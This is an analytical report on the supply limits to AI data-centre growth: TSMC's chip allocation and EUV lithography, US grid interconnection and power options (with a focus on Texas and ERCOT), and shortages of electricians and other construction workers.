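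### How TSMC divides up scarce capacity

TSMC charges less for its wafers than the market would bear, so it has to choose which customers get them. It asks its customers, and the cloud companies they supply, how much they will need, and then discounts the answers. Wei believes that each customer is honest, but says that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive plans to gain on competitors and they can't all succeed.

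TSMC also checks whether customers could use the chips. Its staff look at the location, construction and racks of AI data centres, and by October it had sent teams to the United States to examine power supplies. A developer with a finished building and a power connection therefore has a better case for chips, though it usually has to make that case through a designer such as Nvidia. Finally, TSMC divides the wafers, partly to keep ordinary processors, GPUs and custom accelerators in balance. Nvidia and Apple had the largest allocations in September, according to Chen's supply-chain sources, while Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, won more 3 nm capacity after it sent more designs for production.

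Committing early also affects how many chips a company can get. In a March 2026 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Dylan Patel argued that Nvidia had secured its TSMC allocation early and that Google was struggling to get enough capacity.

Wei says TSMC has restrained its prices because a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase would drive customers out of business. TSMC also has a commercial reason for restraint, since customers commit to its technology about five years before they get chips in volume and would have more reason to help Intel or Samsung catch up if they feared a price shock. Still, *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room* (Li, 2026) reports planned increases for 2027. TSMC's gross margin rose by more than five percentage points in two quarters, from the 62.3% reported in its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).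 *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that by October, supply-chain sources saw the company asserting its bargaining power more openly.

TSMC has a different reason to be cautious about building. It would pay for an idle factory, while its customers bear most of the cost of a shortage. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but isn't sure it won't dip before then, and a factory ordered at the peak could open during the dip. 박 reports that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported that in October the company raised its 2026 sales forecast but kept its investment budget the same. That budget is about 35% of 2026 sales, which TSMC's results and forecasts imply will be about $176 billion.

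Competition, however, gives TSMC a reason to invest more. Wei said in October that the company had no intention of leaving business to others. The average forecast for its 2027 investment among analysts polled by Bloomberg is $75 billion, and the bank UBS forecasts $90 billion.

### Lithography as the lasting limit

Patel argued in the March interview that a longer-lasting limit would come from ASML, whose EUV machines would be the main constraint on AI computing by 2030. A company with enough money can build a factory, but the factory still needs EUV machines, which memory makers also want. 2ooks' *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), a summary of the interview, gives his figures: about 70 machines a year now, about 100 a year by 2030, and 3.5 machines for each gigawatt of AI chips.

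Those figures make a rough test possible. EUV machines work for many years, so the ratio makes most sense as the number needed to produce a gigawatt of chips every year. The 12.4 million accelerators estimated for 2026 would need about 37 GW of site power at 3 kW each. If computing sold grows 2.5-fold a year and computing per watt improves by 40%, the power needed for each year's new chips grows about 1.8-fold:

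| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips on trend (GW a year) | 37 | 67 | 120 | 210 | 380 |

Between 2027 and 2030 ASML would deliver about 350 machines. If all of them were used for AI chips, annual output would rise by 100 GW to about 137 GW, which the trend passes in 2029. If half were, output would reach about 87 GW, which the trend passes in 2028. On these assumptions, Patel is right that lithography would stop the present growth before 2030.

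Funding might become the limit before ASML's output does. At the $30 billion per gigawatt estimated for the example campus, adding 137 GW of capacity a year would cost about $4.1 trillion annually. ASML's output would be the binding constraint only if developers could spend roughly that much, or if most of its machines were still used to make chips for phones and other products.

ASML's output isn't fixed either. An analyst on TSMC's July call noted that ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028. TSMC's finance chief said on the same call that he foresaw no bottleneck to the company's expansion, because it plans with equipment suppliers well in advance. But in June Wei had complained of a shortage of equipment for advanced chips, which the equipment makers blamed on missing components (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In October TSMC again called equipment supply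 tight. Patel's concern already has some support, although these statements cover equipment in general, not only EUV machines.

Packaging by companies other than TSMC should ease the shortage sooner. Intel offers an alternative called EMIB-T, and *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that outside packaging firms are expanding. Wei welcomed the competition because TSMC can sell more wafers if Intel packages some of its processors. But extra packaging capacity helps only while packaging is the tightest step, because the additional chips also need more memory and more time on EUV machines.

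The supply of ASML's machines also limits new factories. Elon Musk's planned chip plant, Terafab, would need them like any other leading-edge factory. TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, on the condition that TSMC runs the plant.

Better chips are a stronger reply to Patel because they get more work out of each wafer. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The difference came from chips that run agents better than their peak arithmetic speed suggests. If such gains continue, a cap on EUV machines would slow the growth in chips more than the growth in useful work.

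## Estimating how much electrical power can be connected, and when

The example campus needs one gigawatt of power, and drawing it from the grid depends on three things. *Generation* is the output that power plants can provide when demand is highest. *Transmission* is the spare capacity on high-voltage lines to carry that output to the site. *Interconnection* is the studies, approvals and construction required before a power plant or large user can join the grid. As with chips, power and crews, whichever of the three allows the least sets the limit.

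Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand peaks. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) found that average demand in 22 US grid areas was only 53% of the peak. There is electricity to spare for most of the year, but there is too little supply in the peak hours and there are too few power lines to the right places.

### How a site joins the grid

Power plants and large users wait in separate queues but go through much the same steps, which Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) describes:

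1. Request: the developer asks to connect a certain number of megawatts at a certain place, usually for a small fee, and joins a first-come, first-served queue.
2. Impact study: the grid operator adds the project to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and looks for lines and equipment that would overload.
3. Upgrade cost: the operator estimates the cost of preventing the overloads, and the developer decides whether to continue. If it does, it gets a second quote for the physical connection.
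4. Agreement: the developer accepts the costs and signs.
5. Construction: the utility builds the upgrades.

The median US power plant that started up in 2005 had waited less than 20 months to connect to the grid. By 2023, the median wait was 55 months. It was five years for plants that started up in 2025, according to *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). National statistics on waits for data centres are scarcer, but Norris and colleagues cite utilities that reported delays of up to 7 to 10 years for large users.

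Withdrawals make the wait longer because each impact study treats the projects ahead in the queue, and the upgrades they will pay for, as if they already existed. Suppose a line has room for 500 MW and three projects apply in order. Project A asks for 400 MW and fits. Project B also asks for 400 MW, which is 300 MW more than the line has left, so it must pay $100 million for a second line that can carry 600 MW. Project C asks for 300 MW, which fills the second line, so it pays nothing. Then B withdraws, so nobody will build the second line. C is now 200 MW over the limit, and the operator has to study it again. C's bill could rise from zero to $100 million. If C withdraws as well, the operator may have to restudy every project behind it.

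According to Works in Progress, 72% of connection requests since 2000 have been withdrawn. If each of three projects ahead in the queue had a 72% chance of leaving, independently of the others, all three would stay about 2% of the time. In one extreme case, a restudy raised a 242 MW wind farm's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was already running. Many requests are speculative because developers apply before they have customers, or apply in several places to find the quickest connection, and longer waits encourage more of these requests.

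Grid operators have responded by studying projects in groups that share the cost of major upgrades, so one withdrawal has less effect on the other projects. Works in Progress argues that this isn't enough while places in the queue are so cheap, and proposes auctioning faster studies. Developers know more than the operator about their own permits and customers, so their bids would show which projects are serious. An auction would improve the order of the queue but wouldn't add transmission lines.

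### How much of the Texas queue is real

According to Works in Progress, data centres seeking connection in Texas in October 2025 would have drawn 143.5 GW, while the record demand on the state's main grid (ERCOT) was 85.9 GW. The US Energy Information Administration's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026) puts that record at 85.5 GW, set in August 2023, and reports a new record of 91.1 GW on 22 July 2026.

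The queue has grown much faster than demand. ERCOT, which operates that grid, counts every user above 75 MW, including factories and cryptocurrency mines. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports that this broader queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive, puts it at about 474 GW in June 2026, more than five times the new record for demand. About 90% of that total is for data centres.

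Very little of this is close to running. ERCOT (2026) broke down the total for April:

| Stage in April 2026 | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under ERCOT's review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Running | 5.9 | 1.3% |

Texas RE monitors the reliability of the Texas grid. Its *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* lists 15.9 GW of new demand with approved studies and another 51 GW under review that could connect by the end of 2028. The total would be about 29 GW if all of the 15.9 GW connects and a quarter of the 51 GW does, which is the proportion of large proposals that the Uptime Institute expects to go ahead. *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the consultancy Ascend Analytics expects Texas demand to peak at 120 GW in 2030. That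 is also 29 GW above the current record, although it covers every kind of demand and a later date. A preliminary ERCOT forecast that counts more of the proposed demand is far higher, at 368 GW for 2032, including more than 250 GW from large users (Texas Tribune, 2026).

A shortage of generation could limit the total even if every study went well. Latitude Media reports that Texas added about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025. Vegas lists another 463 GW of generation in the queue, but solar and batteries make up 72% of it and gas only 17%. Ascend Analytics expects more than 80% of the large users seeking connection to have no matching generation by 2030 (Wilden, 2026, *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*).

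In June 2026 Texas changed how it handles the queue. ERCOT had designed the old process for 40 to 50 projects but received 225 new requests in 2025, and studying them one at a time led to the restudies described above. Under the new process, ERCOT studies all eligible projects together (ERCOT, 2026). The first group, Batch Zero, includes about 205 GW of eligible projects. Each developer must post $50,000 of security per megawatt. For the example campus that is $50 million, less than 0.2% of the cost of building it, so the requirement should discourage speculative applications without deterring serious developers. In spring 2027 ERCOT plans to tell developers how much power each project can have in each year from 2028 to 2032, which may be less than the developer requested. Developers then have to commit money and prove that they control their sites.

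The schedule for the example campus had no row for a grid connection, but we can use these rules to add one for Texas. A developer that decides in January 2027 has missed Batch Zero and can apply to the next batch that summer, in month 6. If that batch moves at the same speed, the developer learns its allocation in month 15 and commits in month 17. The site may then need a large new transformer. Norris and colleagues cite a presidential advisory council that found lead times of two to five years in 2024, up from less than one year in 2020. With that wait, full service would start between months 41 and 77, while the buildings would be ready in month 31. A site where the lines already have spare capacity could connect much sooner.

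### Faster routes and their limits

Developers can power finished buildings in several ways while they wait for full grid service. The entries below for fuel cells and nuclear plants are approximate and based on company announcements.

| Route | Time to power | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines on site | 18–24 months new, a few months if rented | Over 50% more than a large gas plant in some cases | Turbine supply, permits, fuel pipelines |
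| Large gas plant on site | 36–48 months | Cheaper per unit of power | Turbine orders into 2028 |
| Off-grid solar with batteries | 2–4 years | Mostly paid up front | Land and storage |
| Fuel cells | A few months | Usually above grid power | Factory output |
| Restarted nuclear plants | 3–4 years | About $2 billion per GW | Very few suitable plants |
| Flexible demand | Depends on the grid operator | Lost computing or backup equipment | Local lines |
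| Several smaller sites | Depends on each site | Extra networks and staff | Adds no power |

xAI's data centre in Memphis is the best-known case of on-site gas. When it opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so xAI installed 422 MW of turbines. The company planned to move to grid power once the utility had finished its upgrades, keeping the turbines for emergencies. Epoch AI notes that xAI also ran turbines before it had permits for them and took apart a foreign gas plant to import it. An off-grid site also needs spare machines. With 50 MW turbines, a one-gigawatt campus needs 20 running, and four more to cover repairs and maintenance would raise the bill for turbines by a fifth.

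Running a data centre on solar power takes a lot of land because panels produce nothing at night. In sunny parts of the United States, they get the equivalent of about five hours of full midday sun a day. A campus that draws one gigawatt around the clock uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day, so it needs about 4.8 GW of panels. At Epoch AI's figure of 30 square kilometres per gigawatt, the panels would cover about 145 square kilometres, nearly two and a half times the area of Manhattan. The campus would also need 14 gigawatt-hours of batteries to run through 14 hours without useful sun, and it would still need gas for several cloudy days in a row. A report that Epoch AI cites estimates that off-grid solar could power over 1,000 GW of data centres in the US Southwest, and that a site would take about two years. But the report allows one to two years for land and permits and another one to two for construction,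 which adds up to two to four years. In December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data centre powered mainly by solar.

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity without burning it, and developers can add them in small units. Bloom Energy, the leading US supplier, said in 2025 that it could power an entire Oracle data centre within 90 days. It also planned to double its factory capacity to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026, enough for two campuses like the example. Restarted nuclear plants are even scarcer. Owners have announced three US restarts, which would together supply about 2.25 GW: Palisades in Michigan (800 MW), Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (835 MW) and Duane Arnold in Iowa (615 MW).

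Developers can also use smaller grid connections by spreading a training run over several sites. Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs might need 4 to 16 GW by 2030 if past trends continued, which is 0.8 to 3.2 GW per site if divided equally among five sites. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the sites regularly exchange updates. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, an exchange is about 2 terabytes, which would take 1.6 seconds over an assumed link of 10 terabits a second. Exchanges can happen every few seconds, so operators need very fast links or a training method with fewer exchanges. Inference is easier to divide because each site can serve different users. Both training and inference require a grid connection at every site.

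### Flexible demand and the 76 GW estimate

Under *flexible demand*, a data centre cuts its power use when the grid is under strain. The case for this rests largely on an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the US grid could take on 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25%.

They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in the 22 grid areas, which cover 95% of the country's peak demand. For each area, they took the highest summer demand and the highest winter demand as ceilings. They then added a constant block of new demand to every hour and counted whatever rose above the ceiling as power that the new users would have to give up:

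share given up = sum over all hours of max(0, old demand + new demand − ceiling) ÷ (new demand × 8,760 hours)

They enlarged the block until the share cut, averaged over the nine years, reached 0.25%. The blocks for all the areas added up to 76 GW. Allowing cuts of 0.5% raised the total to 98 GW, and 1% raised it to 126 GW.

The 0.25% is a share of the energy a data centre would use in a year at full power, equal to about 22 hours of use. The cuts would be spread over 85 hours a year on average, so the data centre would lose about a quarter of its power during those hours. The average interruption would last 1.7 hours. A data centre could pause some of its work, move it elsewhere or switch to batteries or generators.

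The largest omission from the estimate is transmission. A new user could keep a region's total demand below its past peak and still overload the lines nearby. Norris and colleagues also ignored how quickly power plants can raise or lower their output. They assumed that new users would draw constant power and that everyone else's demand would keep its past pattern. Averaging over nine years also hides the larger cuts that would be needed in years with severe weather. However, they didn't count the reserves that utilities keep above past peaks, which makes the estimate more cautious. Norris and colleagues warn against treating the result as an accurate estimate of what the grid can accept.

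The 76 GW is also spread across the country and open to every new user, not only AI companies. Texas's share is 6.5 GW, about 1.4% of the Texas queue.

Texas now lets a large user connect before the utility finishes the local lines if the user allows ERCOT to reduce its power whenever those lines are congested. A user with its own generators can count them against the transmission capacity it needs. Google has agreed to flexible demand in Indiana and Tennessee. Compulsory schemes are harder to introduce. When PJM, the largest US grid operator, proposed to impose interruptions if too few data centres volunteered, data centre companies objected that existing customers would not face the same requirement.

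Sudden drops in a data centre's power use can also disrupt the grid. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* describes how a data centre disconnecting from PJM's grid made lights flicker from Washington to Chicago. In 2026 Texas regulators approved a rule requiring large users to stay connected through grid disturbances (ERCOT, 2026). A flexible data centre in Texas therefore has to reduce its power use when ERCOT asks, but stay connected during disturbances.

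### Whether money can buy power quickly

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power shortages would probably add months, not years, to construction, because developers with costly chips will pay extra for power so they can start sooner. At the example campus, idle servers would cost about $370 million a month, while tripling the electricity price would add about $70 million.

Works in Progress argues that grid connection is the main limit. It treats on-site power as a stopgap because grid power is more reliable and, on average, cheaper. 404 Media is more pessimistic, estimating that a data centre takes under a year to build but the new energy supply for it can take up to a decade.

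Although their headlines conflict, Epoch AI and Works in Progress both think that the United States has spare electricity outside peak hours, that an ordinary grid connection takes years, and that developers can use turbines to start sooner. Part of their dispute is about which date matters, because a site can get its first power within months but may wait years for full grid service. Rob Gramlich, a grid consultant whom Osmonbekov interviewed, expects data centres either to wait years for full service or to accept connections that the utility can interrupt.

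They differ more on scale, and Epoch AI's own calculation is a way to test that. Epoch AI assumes that AI in the United States will need 100 GW by 2030. Older forecasts project that the country will build about 100 GW of gas plants by then, of which grid planners would count on 80 GW at peak. Installing 40 GW of solar a year for five years would add 200 GW, which Epoch AI divides by five to get 40 GW. Flexible demand adds the 76 GW from Norris and colleagues. The total is 196 GW, nearly twice what AI would need.

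Epoch AI does not put a number on one discount, the share of new gas and solar power that will go to AI, because nobody knows it. The share AI would need can be calculated, however. If flexible demand provides 38 GW, half of its 76 GW, the remaining 62 GW must come from new gas and solar. That is 52% of the 120 GW they would add.

The gas figure also needs checking against turbine supply. GE Vernova plans to make 20 GW of turbines a year from 2026 and 24 GW a year from 2028, while Siemens plans to make 22 GW and then 30 GW a year over the same periods. Together, they would make 192 GW worldwide from 2026 to 2029. US customers provide about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens'. If US customers receive the same shares of the turbines, they would get 56 GW, and planners would count on 45 GW instead of 80 GW. Turbines from Mitsubishi and smaller makers would add to that.

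| Flexible demand provides | Share of new gas and solar that AI needs, on Epoch AI's figures | The same share with 45 GW of gas |
|---|---|---|
| 76 GW | 20% | 28% |
| 38 GW | 52% | 73% |
| Nothing | 83% | More than all of it |

The target looks achievable only if flexible demand works on a scale no grid has tried, or if AI companies buy a very large share of new power plants. Siemens said AI accounted for 65% of its recent orders, but GE Vernova called it a small portion of a backlog that ran into 2028. Part of the 100 GW was already running in 2026, which makes the requirements in every row somewhat easier to meet.

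A large gas plant ordered in December 2026 would start between December 2029 and December 2030, so most of the plants that could help by 2030 are already on order. Subsidies haven't removed the turbine shortage. Texas set up a $9 billion fund for new gas plants, but developers withdrew about 35% of the proposed projects, citing turbine shortages among their reasons, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*.

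On-site generation can spare a developer the wait for grid upgrades, but even an off-grid campus needs transformers and circuit breakers to distribute the power safely. Norris and colleagues cite a wait of 151 weeks for high-voltage circuit breakers in late 2023, and one federal power agency reported waits of up to five and a half years for the highest voltages. Those figures are old enough that a planner should ask suppliers for new quotes. Epoch AI expects manufacturers to expand, as they have in the past, but a developer can't count on that happening in time for a site that opens in two years.

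Local opposition is the hardest obstacle to overcome with money. On 3 August 2026, amid a public backlash, Texas governor Greg Abbott halted grid approvals for data centres until ERCOT had audited 250 to 300 projects, mostly data centres, with about 200 GW of demand (ABC13, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*, 2026). The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW and cost developers up to $15 billion (Sonal Patel, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*, 2026). That is about $0.3 billion per gigawatt, or 1% of the cost of a campus, so most developers would rather wait than give up.

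The delay so far fits Epoch AI's estimate of "months". In August ERCOT still planned to finish the Batch Zero study by April 2027, and by mid-November state environmental regulators were reviewing data centre permits again (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). Even so, no developer could have paid to end the halt sooner. On-site turbines wouldn't have avoided it entirely, because they need environmental permits too. New transmission lines also face opposition. Landowners along the routes of three planned Texas lines, each hundreds of miles long, say regulators give them too little time to take part in the approval process.

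Spending more therefore helps a single developer more than it helps developers as a group. A company that outbids a utility for a turbine can open its campus a year or two earlier, but the utility then has to wait for a later one. The country gains power only as manufacturers raise their output. Siemens, for example, expects to take four years to go from 17 GW of turbines a year to just over 30 GW.

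## Estimating the supply of construction and technical workers

An electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years, about as long as Siemens needs to expand its turbine factories. But a developer short of electricians can hire them away from other sites within days, so a single developer can find enough workers even when there are too few for all developers.

### Who builds and runs the sites

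Electricians install the cables, switchgear and backup power that feed the servers, and pipefitters install the cooling pipes. Line workers build the power lines to the site. Commissioning engineers test the power and cooling under full load before the servers go live. Operators run the finished data centre. In chip factories, technicians run and maintain the machines.

The table's figures for electricians and pay for line workers come from *Electricians*, a career guide by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The other entries are approximate.

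| Group | US jobs | Median pay in 2024 | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 818,700 | $62,350 | 4–5 years |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | About 500,000 | About $63,000 | 4–5 years |
| Power-line workers | About 125,000 | $92,560 | 3–4 years |
| Commissioning engineers | No separate count | No separate figure | A degree or trade, then several years on site |
| Data centre operators | No separate count | No separate figure | A trade or technical course, then months on site |
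| Chip factory technicians | About 30,000 | Varies by factory | Months to two years |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 81,000 openings for electricians each year until 2034. Only about 7,700 of these come from growth, and the other 73,000 or so replace people who leave the trade. About a fifth of electricians are over 55, according to the trade association Associated Builders and Contractors, cited in Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). If those 160,000 people retire over ten years, they will account for 16,000 openings a year, less than a quarter of the replacements. Most of the others who leave probably go to different work, and better pay might keep some of them.

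Staff to run data centres are also getting harder to hire. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that 53% of owners and operators worldwide had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier. The share reporting a gap in electrical skills rose from 25% in 2023 to 38%. In the Uptime Institute's *Data Center Staffing and Hiring Survey Findings* (2025), 55% of operators had increased their spending on salaries, and about 40% said that no more than a tenth of their staff were under 30. The example campus probably needs only a few hundred permanent staff, though, so its owner can afford to outbid other operators.

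### From a building programme to a local workforce

The example campus, with a construction budget of $8.6 billion, needs an estimated 8,600 to 14,300 worker-years. Associated Builders and Contractors uses a simpler rule, that each additional $1 billion of construction spending creates about 3,450 jobs. By that rule, spending $4.3 billion a year for two years would support about 14,800 jobs, compared with an average crew of 4,300 to 7,200 in the first estimate. The rule is best treated as an upper limit, because it covers the whole industry, including office staff, and a data centre spends an unusually large part of its budget on equipment. It also applies only to construction spending. Fortune (2026) puts the combined capital spending of five hyperscalers at $700 billion for the year. Applying the rule to that total would give 2.4 million jobs, even though much of the money buys chips.

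If electricians do 40% of the work on site, the campus needs 3,400 to 5,700 electrician-years. If peak staffing is 50% above the average, 2,600 to 4,300 electricians work there at the busiest time. The next table compares that peak with the number of electricians each area would have at the national rate of 2.4 per 1,000 residents.

| Area | Residents | Electricians | Campus's peak need |
|---|---|---|---|
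| United States | 340 million | 818,700 | 0.3–0.5% of them |
| Texas | 31 million | 75,000 | 3–6% |
| Dallas–Fort Worth | 8.3 million | 20,000 | 13–22% |
| Abilene area | 180,000 | 430 | 6–10 times as many as live there |

The campus would need only a tiny share of the country's electricians, but more than a town like Abilene has. Planners should use the actual numbers the Bureau publishes for each area instead of the national rate.

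If 80 GW of the 100 GW that Epoch AI assumed for US AI in 2030 remains to be built, building it over four years would occupy 69,000 to 114,000 electricians full-time, or 8% to 14% of the trade. Power plants and chip factories would need more electricians from the same workforce. Some of the electricians needed for data centres already work on them, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast implies only 31,000 more electricians in four years. The trade would add about 69,000 at its average pace since 2010, when the Bureau's *Electricians* counted 577,000.

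The rest would have to come from other construction, where there is some slack. The Associated General Contractors of America's *Construction Spending Declines In July From June And A Year Earlier* (2026) found that total spending had fallen while data centre, power and highway work grew. The association's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) found that 37% of firms had cut their headcount by at least 5% in a year, slightly more than had increased it by that much. But not all the workers they let go can wire a data centre. Half the firms said that available candidates lacked the necessary skills or licences, and 81% of firms looking for electricians had trouble finding them.

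### Getting more from the existing workforce

Travelling workers fill most of the gap at a remote site. CNBC found that thousands had come to Abilene since 2025, according to 凤凰网's *一天挖走42名电工、开出三倍高薪* (2026). The developer pays for their lodging and usually offers higher wages. Another region loses these workers while they are there.

Overtime adds hours of labour without adding workers. Hsu (2026), in *Union electricians welcome data center boom*, reports that data centres have given union electricians plenty of overtime. Suppose a crew goes from 40 to 60 hours a week and fatigue cuts its output by 30% in each extra hour. The crew does 54 ordinary hours' worth of work, 35% more than before. At time and a half for overtime, the employer pays for 70 hours, so each ordinary hour's worth of work costs 30% more. A developer with idle servers would accept that cost, but crews can't work such hours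 for years.

Prefabrication moves part of the work to factories, where teams assemble power and cooling units and ship them nearly complete. If factories did a fifth of the electrical work, the example campus's peak need would fall to between 2,100 and 3,400 electricians. The factories still need workers, but can be located where workers are easier to find. Standard designs help because a crew that has fitted out one building can finish an identical one faster. Developers can also stagger the buildings so that electricians move from one to another, which lowers the peak without reducing the total work.

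Training is much slower, since an apprentice who starts in January 2027 will qualify in 2031 or 2032. Company training programmes take just as long to produce fully qualified electricians. Apprentices do 2,000 hours of paid work a year and are useful from their first year, but experienced electricians have to supervise them. Many recruits also leave early. In the contractors' survey, 83% of firms had lost new field employees within 90 days, most often because the job wasn't what they expected. NCCER (2026), the training organisation that helped run the survey, argues that the industry has to work on keeping people as well as attracting them.

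### Immigration rules

Immigrants accounted for all the net growth in the US building trades between 2013 and 2024, according to Harvard research reported in *Amid immigration crackdown, US craft workers increasingly older, foreign-born* (Loria, 2026). If fewer immigrants arrive, the trades will have to recruit more US-born workers to keep growing at the same pace.

In the 2026 contractors' survey, about 29% of firms reported that immigration enforcement had affected them in at least one way in the previous six months. Of all firms surveyed, 16% said their subcontractors had lost workers, and 12% said workers had left or stayed away because of actual or rumoured raids. Loria expects the most pressure in lower-paid trades. Most states require electricians to hold a licence, so the effect on a data centre may appear first in groundwork and concrete, where delays hold up all later work.

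Less immigration also reduces demand for construction. Ken Simonson, the contractors' chief economist, told Fortune (2026) that a population that stops growing will need fewer homes, schools and shops. That could eventually free workers to build data centres, though he expects the wider economic slowdown to affect every kind of construction.

### When labour has delayed a project

Contractors cite labour shortages as a cause of delays more often than anything else. In the 2026 survey, 42% said that a shortage of their own or their subcontractors' workers had delayed projects, while 29% cited electrical equipment. The Associated General Contractors of America's *New Survey Finds Construction Workforce Shortages Are Leading Cause Of Project Delays* (2025) reported a figure of 45% for labour. These surveys cover every kind of construction and don't measure how long the delays lasted.

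Suppliers to data centres also report frequent but mostly limited problems. In the Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025), two-thirds said that staff shortages at their customers' sites had delayed or disrupted their business, but only 6% called the effect major.

Named projects delayed by labour shortages are harder to find, and companies dispute the reports. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Delays Some Data Center Projects for OpenAI to 2028* (2025) cited anonymous sources who said Oracle had moved some completion dates from 2027 to 2028, largely because of labour and material shortages. Oracle denied any delay to the sites it needed for its contract. Jonathan Koomey, a data centre researcher, told Fortune (2025) that shortages were a plausible explanation. Even if the report is right, nobody has said how much of the delay came from labour.

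TSMC's first factory in Arizona is a clearer example, because the company itself blamed a labour shortage. In July 2023 it postponed production from 2024 to 2025, saying too few workers had the skills to install its equipment. It planned to bring experienced technicians from Taiwan, and local unions accused it of using the shortage as an excuse to hire cheaper foreign workers. Volume production began in late 2024, so the delay was shorter than TSMC had announced.

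xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, which had 140 MW running after 122 days, suggests that a determined developer can get around a tight market. At the example campus's ratios, a site of that size needs 1,200 to 2,000 worker-years, or 3,600 to 6,000 people if they have only four months. But xAI moved into an empty factory, which removed much of the building work and lowered that number. The same approach would be difficult at a site seven times as large, and developers would soon run out of suitable buildings.

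Abilene's data centre kept growing quickly while local builders lost staff to it. Scotty Wristen, an Abilene electrician, told CNBC that data centres paid at least three times what he could offer and that another firm had lost 42 workers in one day. 凤凰网 notes that the first figure is Wristen's estimate and the second is hearsay. Chinese financial press coverage and Voltgrid News describe the result as slower and more expensive homebuilding or stronger competition for homebuilders' workers. So far the shortage in Abilene seems to have hurt the employers who couldn't match the data centre's pay.

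### A shortage or a wage that is too low

Trade associations say there is a shortage of workers and ask for more training and legal immigration. Others argue that employers can't find workers at the wage they want to pay, and that higher pay would draw people from other jobs and regions. Both sides have a financial interest, since more workers would hold down contractors' costs and scarcity gives workers more overtime and higher pay.

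Wage evidence up to 2024 favours the second view. Electricians' median pay rose 29%, from $48,250 in 2010 to $62,350 in 2024, while US consumer prices rose about 44%, so pay fell by about 10% after inflation. Over the same period, employers increased the number of electricians by 42%, which would have been very difficult during a severe and lasting shortage. The comparison exaggerates the fall in pay, because 2010 came after a building slump, a growing trade has more low-paid beginners, and the Bureau's pay figures exclude overtime.

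The labor market has tightened since. The Associated General Contractors of America's *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026) reported that construction wages had risen 4.3% in a year, faster than in the economy as a whole, and that fewer experienced people were looking for work. At the end of September, 3.4% of construction jobs were vacant, up from 2.4% a year earlier, according to official data in 财联社's *掀起技工争夺战* (2026). People usually quit when they can get something better, and nearly 200,000 construction workers quit in September, the most in over three years, according to Phillips's *Nearly 200K construction workers quit in September* (2026).

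Vacancies alone can mislead because they can rise when workers change employers, even if the country has no more building work than before. For example, when a data centre hires an electrician from a homebuilder, the homebuilder advertises the vacated job. Phillips (2026) likewise warned in *Construction job openings rose in June as contractors felt staffing woes* that a rise in openings might not mean more demand for projects. Advertised hiring has the same weakness. 凤凰网 cites a 164% rise in hiring of welders and pipefitters in a year, but that figure comes from the job site ZipRecruiter and may partly reflect the same people changing jobs.

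Pay, hours and schedules at the same sites would help to separate the two explanations:

| Evidence to collect | If pay is too low | If too few people have the skills |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies after a large pay rise | Fall within months | Stay high |
| Sites with the highest pay | Fill their jobs and open on time | Still open late |
| Former electricians in other work | Many return | Few exist, or few return |
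| Apprenticeship places | Stay empty until pay rises | Fill, but graduates arrive years later |

The limited evidence suggests that Abilene fits the middle column. A 4.3% rise across all construction is too small to test the first row, and it averages electricians on data centres with roofers on houses. Voltgrid News cites the consultancy Turner & Townsend as finding that data centre construction costs rose 13% in a year, but that figure includes equipment prices.

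The two explanations also apply over different periods. Higher pay can staff one site within a month, and over a few years it can bring former electricians back and lead others to postpone retirement. But someone who starts training as an electrician in 2027 won't be fully trained before 2031, whatever the pay. A lack of trained workers could therefore limit a national programme of 20 GW a year, even if the shortage began because pay was too low.

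Paying more would usually make sense for the example campus. At the assumed $150,000 per worker-year, the crew costs between $1.3 billion and $2.1 billion, so doubling everyone's pay would add 5% to 8% to the cost of the campus. Idle servers cost about $370 million a month, so the raise would cover its cost if it let the campus open four to six months earlier. It would save nothing if the site were still waiting for a transformer or chips.

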